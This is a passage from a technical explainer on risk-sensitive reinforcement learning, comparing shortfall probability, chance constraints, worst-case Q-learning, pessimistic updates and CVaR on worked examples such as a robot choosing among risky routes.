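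Discounting adds to the thresholds that must be tracked, because dividing by γ at every step keeps producing new values of τ. If there are finitely many possible rewards, F computed over a fixed number of steps is piecewise constant in τ, and the computer has to store every jump. Toyonaga and Nakao (2000), in *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, computed F for an example with three states and three actions. After only eight iterations, F had 10,857 jumps for one state. They ran the recursion twice, once assuming no reward after the last step and once assuming the largest possible rewards forever. The true probability lies between the two results, which differed by less than 0.003 for that state. Their discount factor was 0.05, so rewards after the first few steps hardly mattered. With γ = 0.99, hundreds of steps matter, and rounding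 is hard to avoid.

An infinite horizon can also cause the agent to postpone success indefinitely. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that can take a reward of 1 and stop, or take nothing and wait. The objective is a return strictly above 0. Taking the reward at any step achieves this, so waiting one more step always appears as good as taking the reward now. But an agent that always waits gets nothing. The problem arises because the remaining target is exactly 0 and stays 0 however long the agent waits. With a cutoff of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the target grows with each step of waiting and exceeds 1 after 69 steps, so the recursion accounts for the agent having waited too long. A fixed limit on the number of steps also avoids the problem.

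### Limiting the probability instead

Minimising the shortfall probability treats every small reduction as worth any loss of average return. Many designers would rather permit a certain probability of catastrophe and maximise the mean within that limit. The result is a chance-constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[G] subject to Pr(G < c) ≤ δ

where δ is the permitted probability. It plays the same role as the acceptable risk ω in Geibel and Wysotzki's method for labelled error states.

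Xu and Mannor solve this with the same augmented state. At the end of a run, the agent receives two scores, the total reward and a 1 if that total reached the cutoff. Standard linear programming can then maximise the average of the first score while keeping the average of the second high enough. The problem remains NP-hard for large numbers, because deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraint is the same as the earlier problem.

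Unlike before, randomising can help here. Suppose the designer of the two-step example permits a shortfall in up to 40% of runs. Always taking a falls short in 50% of runs. The only deterministic policy that meets the limit takes b whenever it is behind, and its mean return is −0.25. A policy that takes b with probability 0.4 when it is behind falls short in exactly 40% of runs and has a higher mean return of −0.1.

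The designer can also fix δ and look for the highest cutoff for which some policy keeps the probability of a lower return within δ. This amounts to maximising a quantile of the return. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) finds this cutoff by binary search. It solves the problem for a cutoff in the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. For returns between −100 and 10, eleven rounds are enough to locate the best cutoff to within 0.1. The agent then keeps to the plan it made at the start, because if it maximised the quantile afresh at every step, its target would keep changing and it could end up with a worse result than the original plan offered.

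All these methods assume known transition probabilities, an assumption that Lu and Yi (2026) drop in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. In their setting, a catastrophe is a discounted total cost above a budget d, which is a return below −d if each cost counts as a negative reward. Their algorithm computes the probability of exceeding the budget from every combination of state, time and remaining budget. It rounds the starting budget down and each cost up, so rounding never understates that probability.

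The agent first samples the next state many times for every action in every state. The recursion then uses the most dangerous transition probabilities consistent with the samples. If a policy's overrun probability is at most δ under these transition probabilities, the policy satisfies the constraint with high confidence. The agent can use the same samples to evaluate every policy, so it doesn't have to test policies one at a time, which matters because their number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

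Lu and Yi conclude that a problem can be hard to compute without needing an unusual amount of data. Part of the data requirement in their bound grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is a safety margin. The guarantee compares the agent's return only with policies whose rounded overrun probability is at most δ − ρ, where δ is the permitted overrun probability. Since ρ can't exceed δ, 1/ρ² is at least a million when δ is one in a thousand. They also prove a lower bound on the data needed, which matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Their results assume that each action has only a few possible next states. They also assume a solver for the planning problem, so the NP-hardness remains.

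They tested the algorithm on a simulated power network with a battery that the agent could charge, discharge or leave idle. They allowed a 15% probability of exceeding the overload budget of 0.3. For comparison, a second method limited the mean overload to 0.045. That limit also guarantees that the probability of exceeding the budget is at most 15%, since a higher probability would push the mean above 0.045, but it excludes many policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

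With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained method produced a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best deterministic policy every time. The method based on the mean produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with a million, its average return was 4.455, against 4.464 for the best policy. The chance-constrained method therefore improves the return by only about 0.2%, and its larger advantage here is that it needs far fewer samples.

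The same idea works when the designer has labelled forbidden states. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) limits the probability that a system ever violates a constraint on its state. The method adds a record of past violations to the state, so that only the first violation in a run counts. A run can have at most one first violation, so the probability of any violation is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the first violation happens at that step. Standard methods need the limit to be on a sum of this kind.

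### Learning without a model

An agent can apply Q-learning to the augmented state without knowing or estimating the transition probabilities. *R2L* tests this on a traveller who must cross a road network within a time budget, where the travel time on each road is random. After 20 million training episodes on a 5 by 5 grid, the traveller's choices depended on the remaining time as well as the location. At one junction near the middle, the traveller went down with less than about 17 units of time left, and right with more. A neural-network version handled grids of up to 60 by 60, where training took about 800 million steps and 16.5 hours on one workstation.

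The recursion in *R2L* differs from the one derived above. It subtracts the reward from the target without dividing by γ, and it multiplies the probability of success by γ at every step. When γ is below 1, this multiplication favours reaching the target early over reaching it reliably. For γ = 0.99, a 90% chance of success in one step scores 0.891, but a 95% chance in ten steps scores only 0.859. The experiments used γ = 0.99 even though the travel-time problem has no discounting, so a detour of two extra roads lowered a route's score by about 2%. Anyone using the algorithm for runs that end should set γ to 1, or use the correct update for τ if the return is discounted.

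A learned policy can also work for several cutoffs, because the cutoff only sets the starting value of τ. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one neural network agent to reach different scores in Pong, choosing the score by setting the agent's initial stock. The agent's task was to hit a given score. When the objective is instead the probability of exceeding a level, they guarantee success only for runs of limited length.

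Some methods with a similar form have nearly the opposite purpose. For rewards between 0 and 1, the mean equals the probability of exceeding a level, averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the logarithm of that probability instead, which multiplies the learning signal at each level by 1/p, where p is the probability of exceeding it. A high level that the agent exceeds 1% of the time gets a weight of 100. A low level that it exceeds 99.9% of the time gets a weight of 1.001, so the rare failures to exceed it count hardly more than they do in the ordinary mean.

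### Depth, gambling and indifference

As the comparison of routes B and C showed, the shortfall probability does not depend on how far a return falls below the cutoff. A related measure, the buffered probability of exceedance, takes that distance into account.

In a problem with several steps, ignoring the size of a shortfall also makes the agent gamble when it is behind. The switching policy in Xu and Mannor's example does this, but the odds there are fairly good. Suppose instead that action b gives +1 with probability 0.01 and −1,000 otherwise. An agent that is behind still takes b, because a 1% chance of reaching the cutoff is better than none. Compared with always taking a, this lowers the shortfall probability from 0.5 to 0.495 and the mean return from 0 to about −495.

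If the agent can't reach the cutoff, every action has a shortfall probability of 1, and the objective gives no reason to prefer a small further loss to a huge one. The agent is also indifferent when every action is certain to clear the cutoff, so it may pass up extra reward that carries no risk of a shortfall. A designer can break such ties by mean return, but this helps only when the probabilities are exactly equal. The agent will still choose an action with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the cutoff over one with no chance, whatever their mean returns. Learned probabilities also contain errors, so two actions that can't reach the cutoff will rarely have identical estimates. Ignoring small differences is safer, but the designer then has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

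Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, finds that agents that maximise the ordinary discounted mean can also gamble near a catastrophe, as agents that minimise a shortfall probability do. In Chen's model, the agent's position is a number, such as an amount of money, and each reward equals the change in position. At every step, the agent chooses between a safe action with a fixed result and a risky one. If its position falls to 0 or below, it enters a catastrophic state that it can never leave.

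In one example, the safe action adds 1, and the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action is better on average for a single step, but the agent takes the safe one in the 30 positions nearest the catastrophe, where a loss would cause it. In another example, both actions lower the agent's position on average. The safe action subtracts 16, and the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50. The risky action is now worse on average, yet the agent takes it in the 16 positions nearest the catastrophe, because there the safe action leads to catastrophe on the next step, whereas a win postpones it. Postponement helps even though catastrophe is certain in the long run, because discounting gives a later catastrophe less weight.

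Chen found gambling in the positions nearest the catastrophe in all 69 declining environments tested. An ordinary Q-learning agent also learned to gamble this way without knowing the transition probabilities. So if a trained agent takes desperate risks near a boundary, we can't conclude that it was minimising a shortfall probability.

The two kinds of agent gamble under different conditions, though. Chen's agent gambles when the safe action offers no lasting escape from ruin, and it becomes cautious near the boundary when the safe action leads away from it. An agent that minimises the shortfall probability gambles whenever the safe action would leave it below the cutoff, even if the safe loss is tiny. In Xu and Mannor's example, an agent that maximises the mean always takes action a. Both Chen's agent and the shortfall minimiser gamble because the penalty for catastrophe is the same however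 far they go past the boundary or cutoff. A penalty that grew with that distance would make the gamble less attractive.

Gambling when behind can be reasonable if everything below the cutoff is equally bad. A traveller who misses the last flight by a minute is no better off than one who misses it by an hour, so a risky shortcut makes sense for someone running late. A company's owners may likewise see little difference between a small bankruptcy and a large one, but its creditors bear the additional loss. Before using this objective, a designer should ask whether all returns below the cutoff are equally bad for everyone affected, not just for the person who chose the cutoff.

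## Updating values by the worst outcome

An agent that minimises the shortfall probability may risk a huge loss for a slim chance of reaching the cutoff. An agent that maximises its worst-case return avoids that gamble because it ranks each action by the lowest return that can follow. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this criterion as an alternative to the mean and gave a version of Q-learning for it. It is usually called the minimax criterion because Heger wrote about costs, so the agent minimises its maximum cost.

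García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example of two policies, π and μ.

| Policy | Mean return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The mean return of μ equals its lowest return, so its return never varies. An agent that maximises the mean chooses π, which averages one more unit per run, while an agent that maximises the worst case chooses μ, whose lowest return is 266 higher. With a cutoff of 100, only π can fall below it. With a cutoff of 0, neither can, but the worst-case agent still gives up one unit of average return by choosing μ, because its criterion doesn't involve the cutoff.

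### The worst-case Bellman equation

Let Q̂(s, a) be the highest return that the agent can guarantee after taking action a in state s. Suppose the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′. The agent chooses its next action there, so from s′ it can guarantee max Q̂(s′, a′), and its guaranteed total is r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′). But the agent doesn't choose r and s′, so it can count only on the lowest of these totals:

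Q̂(s, a) = min [r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

The minimum is taken over every reward and next state that can follow action a in state s, and the maximum over the actions available in s′. The ordinary Bellman equation has an average in place of the minimum, so it includes transition probabilities that this equation does not. Coraluppi and Marcus point out in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* that a run's probability matters only in whether it is zero.

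Someone who knows which transitions are possible can solve the equation by repeated sweeps, as before. Taking a minimum never increases the largest error in the values, so each sweep still reduces that error to at most γ times its previous size. At the junction, the worst-case values of the three routes are 8, −100 and −10, so the robot takes A. At the entrance to the corridor, the value is −1 + 0.99 × 8 = 6.92. A robot that goes on to take A gets a return of at least 6.92 from there in every run, whereas the ordinary value of 8.86 was an average over runs.

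### What the worst case says about a cutoff

If a problem has finitely many states, actions and rewards and a limited number of steps, a policy has finitely many possible returns, each with positive probability. If the lowest of them is at least c, no run can fall below c. If the lowest is below c, that return alone makes the shortfall probability positive. Therefore

worst-case return ≥ c exactly when Pr(G < c) = 0

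A designer can solve the worst-case equation once, before choosing a cutoff, and then compare the value of the starting state with any cutoff c. If the value is at least c, the agent has found a policy that never leads to a catastrophe. The agent can also ignore its past rewards, as it can when it maximises the mean.

If the value is below c, no policy can rule out a catastrophe, and the policy with the best worst case may have catastrophes more often than necessary. In Xu and Mannor's two-step example, always taking the safe action has the best worst case, but its return falls below c in half of all runs, twice as often as the switching policy's.

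The worst case also depends on whether the number of steps is limited. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.5 at each attempt, and each attempt gives a reward of −1. The robot needs two attempts on average, but with no step limit it can fail any number of times in a row, so its undiscounted return has no lower bound. With γ = 0.99, the possible returns approach −100 without reaching it, and the worst-case equation gives the door a value of −100. A return below −99 takes at least 459 attempts, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹³⁸, but a worst-case agent would still choose a certain return of −99 over trying the door.

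### One minimum per run or one per step

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) distinguishes two ways to measure risk over many steps. A static criterion applies the risk measure once, to the whole discounted return. An iterated criterion applies it at every step. The Bellman equation works step by step, so it produces the iterated criterion, but a designer usually cares about the static one.

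For most criteria, planning step by step and optimising over the whole return give different policies. *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* (Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel) gives a two-step example in which the agent maximises its mean return but must have at least a 50% chance of a positive one. The best policy that doesn't randomise has a mean of 1.12. Its chance of a positive return is only 20% in one of the two intermediate states but 60% in the other, which it reaches four times as often, so its overall chance is 52%. An agent that plans step by step and demands 50% in each state separately gets a mean of only 0.92. It can't offset a low chance in one state with a high chance in the other, because when it plans for one state it doesn't yet know how often it will reach the other.

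When the criterion is the minimum return, a good outcome in one state can't make up for a bad one in another, however often the agent reaches each. The lowest return over all runs is the lowest of the minimums for the separate branches. The static and iterated criteria therefore coincide, and an agent that maximizes the worst-case return from every state also maximizes it for the whole run.

### Q̂-learning

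An agent that doesn't know which transitions are possible can learn the worst-case values from experience. Heger's Q̂-learning keeps a table, as Q-learning does, and replaces an entry whenever the new target is lower:

Q̂(s, a) ← min { Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) }

The entries have to start high, because the update can lower an entry but never raise it. An entry that starts below its true value may stay wrong forever. If rewards are discounted and can be positive, the highest reward divided by 1 − γ is a safe starting value. For rewards up to 10 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,000. At the junction, every run ends after one step, so 20 is high enough.

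The first trip down route A lowers its entry from 20 to 8, where it stays. The first ordinary trip down route B lowers B's entry to 10, where it stays until the first crash, which comes after 1,000 tries on average. The crash permanently lowers the entry to −100. In ordinary Q-learning, B's entry soon recovered from the same crash.

Q̂-learning needs no learning rate because it doesn't average anything. Each relevant transition has to occur only once, if the entries for the next state are already correct. For example, the corridor's entry can't reach 6.92 until both B and C have gone wrong and the robot has crossed the corridor again.

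Suppose the robot always takes the route with the highest entry. It soon finds that A gives 8 and that B and C seem to give 10, so it keeps using B and C until a disaster has happened on each. This takes 1,500 trips on average and exactly two disasters, after which the robot always takes A. An agent that learns this way has to experience each catastrophe once before it can avoid it.

García and Fernández describe the Q̂ value as essentially a lower bound on value, which is true once learning has finished. While the agent is still learning, an entry that started high enough is at or above the true worst-case value, so if the entry for B is 10 after 900 uneventful trips, B's worst-case return could still be lower. The number of trips needed to finish learning depends on how rare the least likely relevant transition is.

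*A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) extended much of the convergence theory for ordinary reinforcement learning to the worst-case criterion. Convergence to the right values is no longer guaranteed when a neural network replaces the table of values. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) analysed how much performance an agent can lose by acting on approximate values.

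### Noise and permanent mistakes

An update that never raises an entry also cannot correct one that is too low. If engineers repair the fault on route B, the route's entry stays at −100 until someone resets it.

Noisy measurements are worse, because they keep producing new errors. Suppose route A always returns 8, but the robot's sensor adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors cancel in an average, but the lowest of 100 readings is about 5.5 on average, the lowest of 1,000 about 4.8, and the lowest of a million about 3.1. The entry for A therefore keeps falling as long as the robot uses the route. A single faulty reading of −500 would permanently put A below both risky routes. The designer can discard implausibly low readings, but might then discard a real catastrophe too.

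Even when the rewards are truly random, the worst-case return combines the worst outcomes at every step, however unlikely that combination is. Suppose each of 100 steps gives +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, without discounting. The mean return is 0, and only about 4 runs in 100,000 return −4 or less. The worst case is −10, which requires 100 bad steps in a row and has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An agent that maximizes its worst-case return would still choose a certain return of −9 over these 100 steps.

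### Four minima that are easily confused

Many reinforcement learning algorithms take a minimum and are often described with words like "pessimistic" or "conservative", but they don't all protect against the same thing. Heger's algorithm takes the minimum over the rewards and next states that the environment may produce.

In 2003, Chris Gaskett proposed β-pessimistic Q-learning, which takes a minimum over the agent's own next actions:

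Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ((1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)]

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. García and Fernández's survey prints the rule without the final −Q(s, a), but the rule doesn't work without that term. With η = 0.1, each trip down A would add 0.8 to its entry, which would pass 80 after about 100 trips and keep growing. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) uses the same mixture and includes the term.

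Klima and colleagues define the weight as the probability that an attacker takes control at the next step and picks the worst action for the agent. Their method can also represent a random malfunction by replacing the attacker's choice with a random one. The agent can prepare for these events without experiencing them because the designer specifies their probability and nature in advance. This is an advantage over Q̂-learning for dangers of this kind.

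This update does not reduce the danger at the junction, because each route ends the run and leaves no next action to take a minimum over. Whatever the value of β, the entries settle at the ordinary means of 8, 9.89 and 9.96, and the robot takes C. One step earlier, in the corridor, setting β to 1 gives a value of −1 + 0.99 × 8 = 6.92. Heger's rule gives the same value, but only because route A has both the lowest mean and the best worst case.

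With β = 1, Gaskett's rule averages over what the environment does and assumes that the agent always picks its worst action. Heger's minimax algorithm assumes that the environment produces the worst possible outcome and that the agent picks its best action. These assumptions are nearly opposite, but García and Fernández equate the two rules, as do Law (2005) in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* and Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues (2024) in *SQT*.

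The mix-up may come from translating between costs and rewards. Soffair and colleagues print Heger's rule for costs, and their formula is correct:

Q(s, a) ← max { Q(s, a), cost + γ min Q(s′, a′) }

However, they label the inner minimum "pessimistic". When Q measures cost, that minimum is the agent choosing its lowest-cost action, and the pessimism comes from the outer maximum. Rewriting the rule for rewards requires swapping both operations. If the minimum over actions stayed, the agent would assume that it will choose its own worst action.

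Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021) mix the same maximum and minimum in *Balanced Q-learning* but adjust the weight during learning. Their β multiplies the maximum, so β = 1 is the optimistic end. The weight moves towards the maximum when the target is above the old entry and towards the minimum when it is below. They prove that the entries converge to more risk-averse values than those of Q-learning. But the weight responds to the agent's estimation errors, so a designer can't use it to set a level of protection against a particular catastrophe.

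These methods are mainly meant to reduce overestimation, which is also the reason for taking a minimum over several critics, the neural networks that estimate action values. Overestimation arises because a maximum over noisy estimates tends to select ones that are too high. In one of the test problems in *Balanced Q-learning*, the agent can either stop with a reward of 0 or continue to a state with eight actions. In one version, each action gives a random reward drawn uniformly between −1.1 and 0.9, so continuing is worth −0.1 on average. But after the agent has tried each action once, the highest of its eight estimates is about 0.68 on average, so continuing looks better than stopping.

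TD3 counters overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Soffair and colleagues object that this causes underestimation, which leads to poor exploration. Their own method subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the critics. On a simulated humanoid, it earned 20% more reward than TD7, a successor of TD3. Every critic in these methods estimates a mean return, and TD3 takes the minimum to make that estimate more accurate.

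A minimum can also be taken over models, when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and plans for the least favourable set it considers possible. The table shows how each minimum affects the value of route B when the designer isn't sure whether the crash probability is 0.001 or 0.02, and two critics have estimated B's value at 9.8 and 10.0.

| Minimum over | Protects against | Value of route B |
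|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next states | Bad luck | −100 |
| The agent's own next actions | Loss of control | 9.89 |
| Models | Ignorance of the probabilities | 7.8 |
| Critics | Overestimation | 9.8 |

### An agent that jumps off the cliff

Gaskett tested Q̂-learning on a version of the cliff problem with a partly random environment. According to Law, an agent that always chose the action with the highest entry learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square.

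This behavior follows from the worst-case criterion, not from a failure of learning. If the agent can slip over the edge on every route, the worst case of every route includes a fall, and the routes differ only in the penalties accumulated before it. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100, without discounting. Jumping at once returns −100, while taking three steps and then slipping returns −103. The agent would jump even if 999 in 1,000 crossings were to succeed, since the calculation doesn't include the probability of slipping.

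When the agent took some exploratory actions at random, it learned a different path, very close to the edge, even though the method is meant to avoid risk. This is probably because once a fall is possible everywhere, the worst case is the same for a path where falls are common as for one where they are rare.

Gaskett's own rule with β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic, although the agent sometimes reached the goal. A weight of 0.5 is very high for a task with many steps. It amounts to assuming that the agent loses control at half of its steps on average, so the chance of keeping control for ten steps beside the cliff is less than 1 in 1,000. With β = 0.01, that chance would be about 90%. A suitable weight therefore depends on the length of the task.

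Gaskett concluded that the minimax criterion suits games against an opponent but not other problems. I think that goes too far, because the experiment used an environment in which no policy was safe, and the criterion has little to offer there. It does find the safe route at the junction.

### Is the worst case too restrictive?

According to García and Fernández, Mihatsch and Neuneier raised a broader objection in 2002, that the criterion is too restrictive because it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. The objection applies even when a safe option exists. If the junction had a fourth route that always returned −99, a worst-case agent would rank it above B, even though B returns 10 in 999 out of 1,000 runs.

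Mihatsch and Neuneier's alternative, which Law describes, gives different weights to outcomes that are better and worse than expected. It multiplies the difference between the target and the old entry by 1 − κ when the target is higher and by 1 + κ when it is lower. With κ = 0, this is Q-learning. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019) explains that the rule approaches the worst-case criterion as κ approaches 1.

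An entry settles where the weighted upward and downward corrections balance. For route B, that is the value Q at which

(1 − κ) × 0.999 × (10 − Q) = (1 + κ) × 0.001 × (Q + 100)

Solving this for several values of κ, and the matching equation for C, gives the following entries.

| κ | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9.89 | 9.96 | C |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7.95 | 9.27 | C |
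| 0.99 | 8 | −8.27 | 4.30 | A |
| 0.999 | 8 | −63.35 | −6.00 | A |

The rule covers the range between the mean and the worst case, but its parameter κ is hard to set. Most of the change happens when κ is close to 1, so a designer who chose 0.9 to be cautious would get a robot that still takes C. The parameter also has no direct connection to a cutoff or to an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

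Heger also suggested a less pessimistic criterion, which ignores the lowest returns as long as their total probability is below some level α. With α = 0.01, it ignores the disasters on B and C and treats both routes as certain returns of 10. It therefore can't protect against a catastrophe that is rarer than α.

García and Fernández answer the objection by saying that the minimax criterion is useful when avoiding risk is imperative. This is most convincing when the catastrophe is unacceptable at any probability the designer can't rule out and some policy avoids it completely. Both can be true of a robot that works near people and can stop safely whenever someone approaches. The designer can test the second condition by checking whether the highest worst-case return of any policy is at least the threshold c. If it isn't, as on Gaskett's cliff, the designer needs another criterion.

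The worst case has a further advantage when probabilities are uncertain, because it doesn't depend on them. But the designer still has to know which outcomes are possible, and in a model written by hand, this means judging which ones to include. If the model of the junction allowed a meteorite to hit the robot on any route, all three routes would have the same worst case.

### The best mean above a guaranteed floor

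A pure worst-case agent has no use for average return, even when every option it is considering is safe. Coraluppi and Marcus therefore combine the two criteria. In terms of returns, their mixed objective is

maximise E[G] subject to worst-case return ≥ c

In a finite problem, this is the chance-constrained problem with a permitted catastrophe probability of zero. With a cutoff of 0, the robot at the junction has to take A. With a cutoff of −20, it may also take C, and does because C has the higher mean. No cutoff makes it take B, since C is better in both respects. In Heger's example, an agent with a cutoff of 0 chooses π and gets one more unit of average return than a pure worst-case agent.

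The drawback is that the agent has to keep track of past rewards again. Suppose the robot receives 0 or 20 with equal probability before it reaches the junction, and the cutoff is 0. It has to take A after a reward of 0, but it can take C after a reward of 20, because even C's disaster would leave it with 10. This policy has a mean return of 18.98, compared with 18 for always taking A. The robot can't take B in either case, because B's disaster would leave it with −80 at best.

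Randomising doesn't help here, although it did when the designer permitted a positive probability of catastrophe. If the agent picks between two policies at random, its mean return lies between theirs, but its worst case is the lower of their two worst cases. Coraluppi and Marcus conclude that every efficient policy is deterministic, where efficient means that no other policy does at least as well on both the mean and the worst case.

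For discounted problems that never end, the method plans over a long but finite number of steps. The resulting policy's mean return is within a small ε of the best, but its worst-case return may also fall below the bound c by ε. If c is a hard limit, the designer should therefore plan for c + ε, provided some policy can meet it.

Coraluppi and Marcus prefer the mixed objective to exponential utility, an older criterion that penalises variable returns. They support this with an example in which exponential utility selects an inefficient policy. The example has three options, which are expressed as returns below.

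| Option | Possible returns | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or −2, equally likely | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1.01 in 98% of runs, −0.01 in 1%, −2.01 in 1% | −1.01 | −2.01 |
| 3 | always −1.02 | −1.02 | −1.02 |

With a mild aversion to risk, exponential utility selects option 2, which is slightly worse than option 1 in both mean and worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus count this against exponential utility. But with a cutoff of −1.5, option 1 is a catastrophe in half of runs, while option 2 is a catastrophe in only one run in a hundred, for an average loss of 0.01. A designer choosing between them would have good reason to take option 2, though this reason isn't apparent from the mean or the worst case.

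## Averaging over the worst outcomes

Good runs can outweigh a disaster in the mean return, and the worst-case return doesn't depend on how rare the disaster is. Several criteria fall between these two. One averages the return over only the worst fraction α of outcomes, where the designer chooses α.

### A quantile and a tail average

Value at risk (VaR) is the boundary of the worst fraction, or in other words the α-quantile of the return:

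VaRα(G) = min { z : Pr(G ≤ z) ≥ α }

Heger's less pessimistic alternative to the worst case, known as the α-value, is in essence the same number.

A policy's VaR is at least c whenever its shortfall probability for the cutoff c is below α. Maximising VaR is therefore the quantile problem that Gilbert and colleagues solved by binary search, and it has the same weakness as the shortfall probability. At α = 0.01, the three routes have VaRs of 8, 10 and 10. The disasters on B and C don't affect their VaRs, and B's VaR would still be 10 if its disaster returned −1,000,000.

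Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs, rather than the return at the boundary of that fraction. For B at α = 0.01, the worst hundredth of runs consists of the disaster, with probability 0.001, and ordinary runs, with probability 0.009. The average is (0.001 × (−100) + 0.009 × 10)/0.01 = −1. The same calculation gives 6 for C and 8 for A, so the robot takes A.

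Many papers define CVaR as the average return given that the return is at or below the VaR, as do Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. That is correct for continuous distributions but can go badly wrong for others. B's VaR is 10 and every run on B returns 10 or less, so this definition gives the ordinary mean of 9.89. Counting only returns strictly below the VaR gives −100, which is also wrong. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, therefore use a more general formula when outcomes are discrete:

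CVaRα(G) = max over x of { x − E[(x − G)⁺]/α }

Here x is a trial cutoff, and (x − G)⁺ is the amount by which the return G falls short of x, or 0 if it doesn't. For B, x = 8 gives −2.8, x = 10 gives −1 and x = 12 gives −199. The maximum is −1, at x = 10, which is the VaR.

CVaR is also the mean under distorted probabilities, which give the worst outcomes up to 1/α times their real probability. At α = 0.01, B's disaster is treated as having probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. At α = 1, the probabilities are undistorted, so CVaR equals the mean. As α falls towards 0, CVaR falls towards the worst case, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

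| α | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9.89 | 9.96 | C |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8.90 | 9.60 | C |
| 0.03 | 8 | 6.33 | 8.67 | C |
| 0.01 | 8 | −1 | 6 | A |
| 0.001 | 8 | −100 | −10 | A |

When α is at least 0.001, B's CVaR is 10 − 0.11/α, so A beats B only if α is below 0.055. A beats C only if α is below 0.02. So a designer who wants the robot to take A needs to know roughly how rare the disasters are, which was also the problem with choosing a penalty.

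According to Liu and colleagues, there is no generally accepted procedure for choosing α. People follow regulations or try several values, and studies of energy systems often use values between 0.1 and 0.01. At the junction, the robot takes C at one end of that range and A at the other. Researchers can also estimate α from behaviour. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan used CVaR to reanalyse people's choices in a standard psychological task and found substantial risk aversion, which earlier researchers had interpreted as a habit of repeating choices.

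### Turning the tail average back into a cutoff

A designer who already has a cutoff c can set the tail average to c and solve for α, instead of fixing α and computing the tail average. The result is called the buffered probability of exceedance because it was first used for costs, where the danger is exceeding a limit. For returns, it is the fraction of runs, counted from the worst up, whose average is exactly c. With a cutoff of 0, solving 10 − 0.11/α = 0 gives 0.011 for B.

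| Route | Shortfall probability | Buffered probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.004 |

B is now more dangerous than C, because the buffered probability takes account of how far a return falls below the cutoff. It is never lower than the shortfall probability, so a limit on the first also limits the second. It equals

min over a ≥ 0 of E[(1 + a(c − G))⁺]

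For B, the minimum is at a = 0.1. An ordinary run then counts as 0 in the average and the disaster counts as 11, whereas the disaster counts as 1 in the shortfall probability.

The buffer in buffered probability consists of good runs, which a designer may not want to count. If B's ordinary return rose from 10 to 20, its buffered probability would drop from 0.011 to 0.006, even though its disaster would be as frequent and as deep as before. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 would also rise from −1 to 8, the same as route A's. The average depth below the cutoff, E[(c − G)⁺], would stay at 0.1, so it is the better measure for a designer who thinks that good runs can't make up for catastrophes.

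### One tail for the whole run

The static criterion applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole run. The general formula splits the problem into two searches. The agent first finds, for each x, the policy with the smallest average shortfall below x, and then picks the best x. Like minimising the shortfall probability, the first search needs the state augmented with the remaining target, but the penalty now grows with the depth of the shortfall instead of being fixed.

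This changes the agent's behaviour once x is out of reach. Each unit of average return then removes one unit of average shortfall, so the agent maximises the mean. It would turn down a gamble with a 1% chance of +1 and a 99% chance of −1,000, which the shortfall minimiser accepted. More generally, for a given x, it never prefers a gamble to a sure reward at least as high as the gamble's mean. It is still indifferent among returns above x.

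Bäuerle and Ott introduced this use of the augmented state in 2011. In their version, the agent gets no signal about its shortfall until the run ends, which makes learning slow. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, instead reward each step by the amount it reduces the remaining shortfall. An agent that still needs 5 and earns 2 is rewarded 2, and one that needs 1 and earns 3 is rewarded 1. Muni and colleagues prove that repeated sweeps then converge to the right values from any bounded starting point. With the older equation, sweeps from such a starting point can converge to an uninformative value of 0 everywhere.

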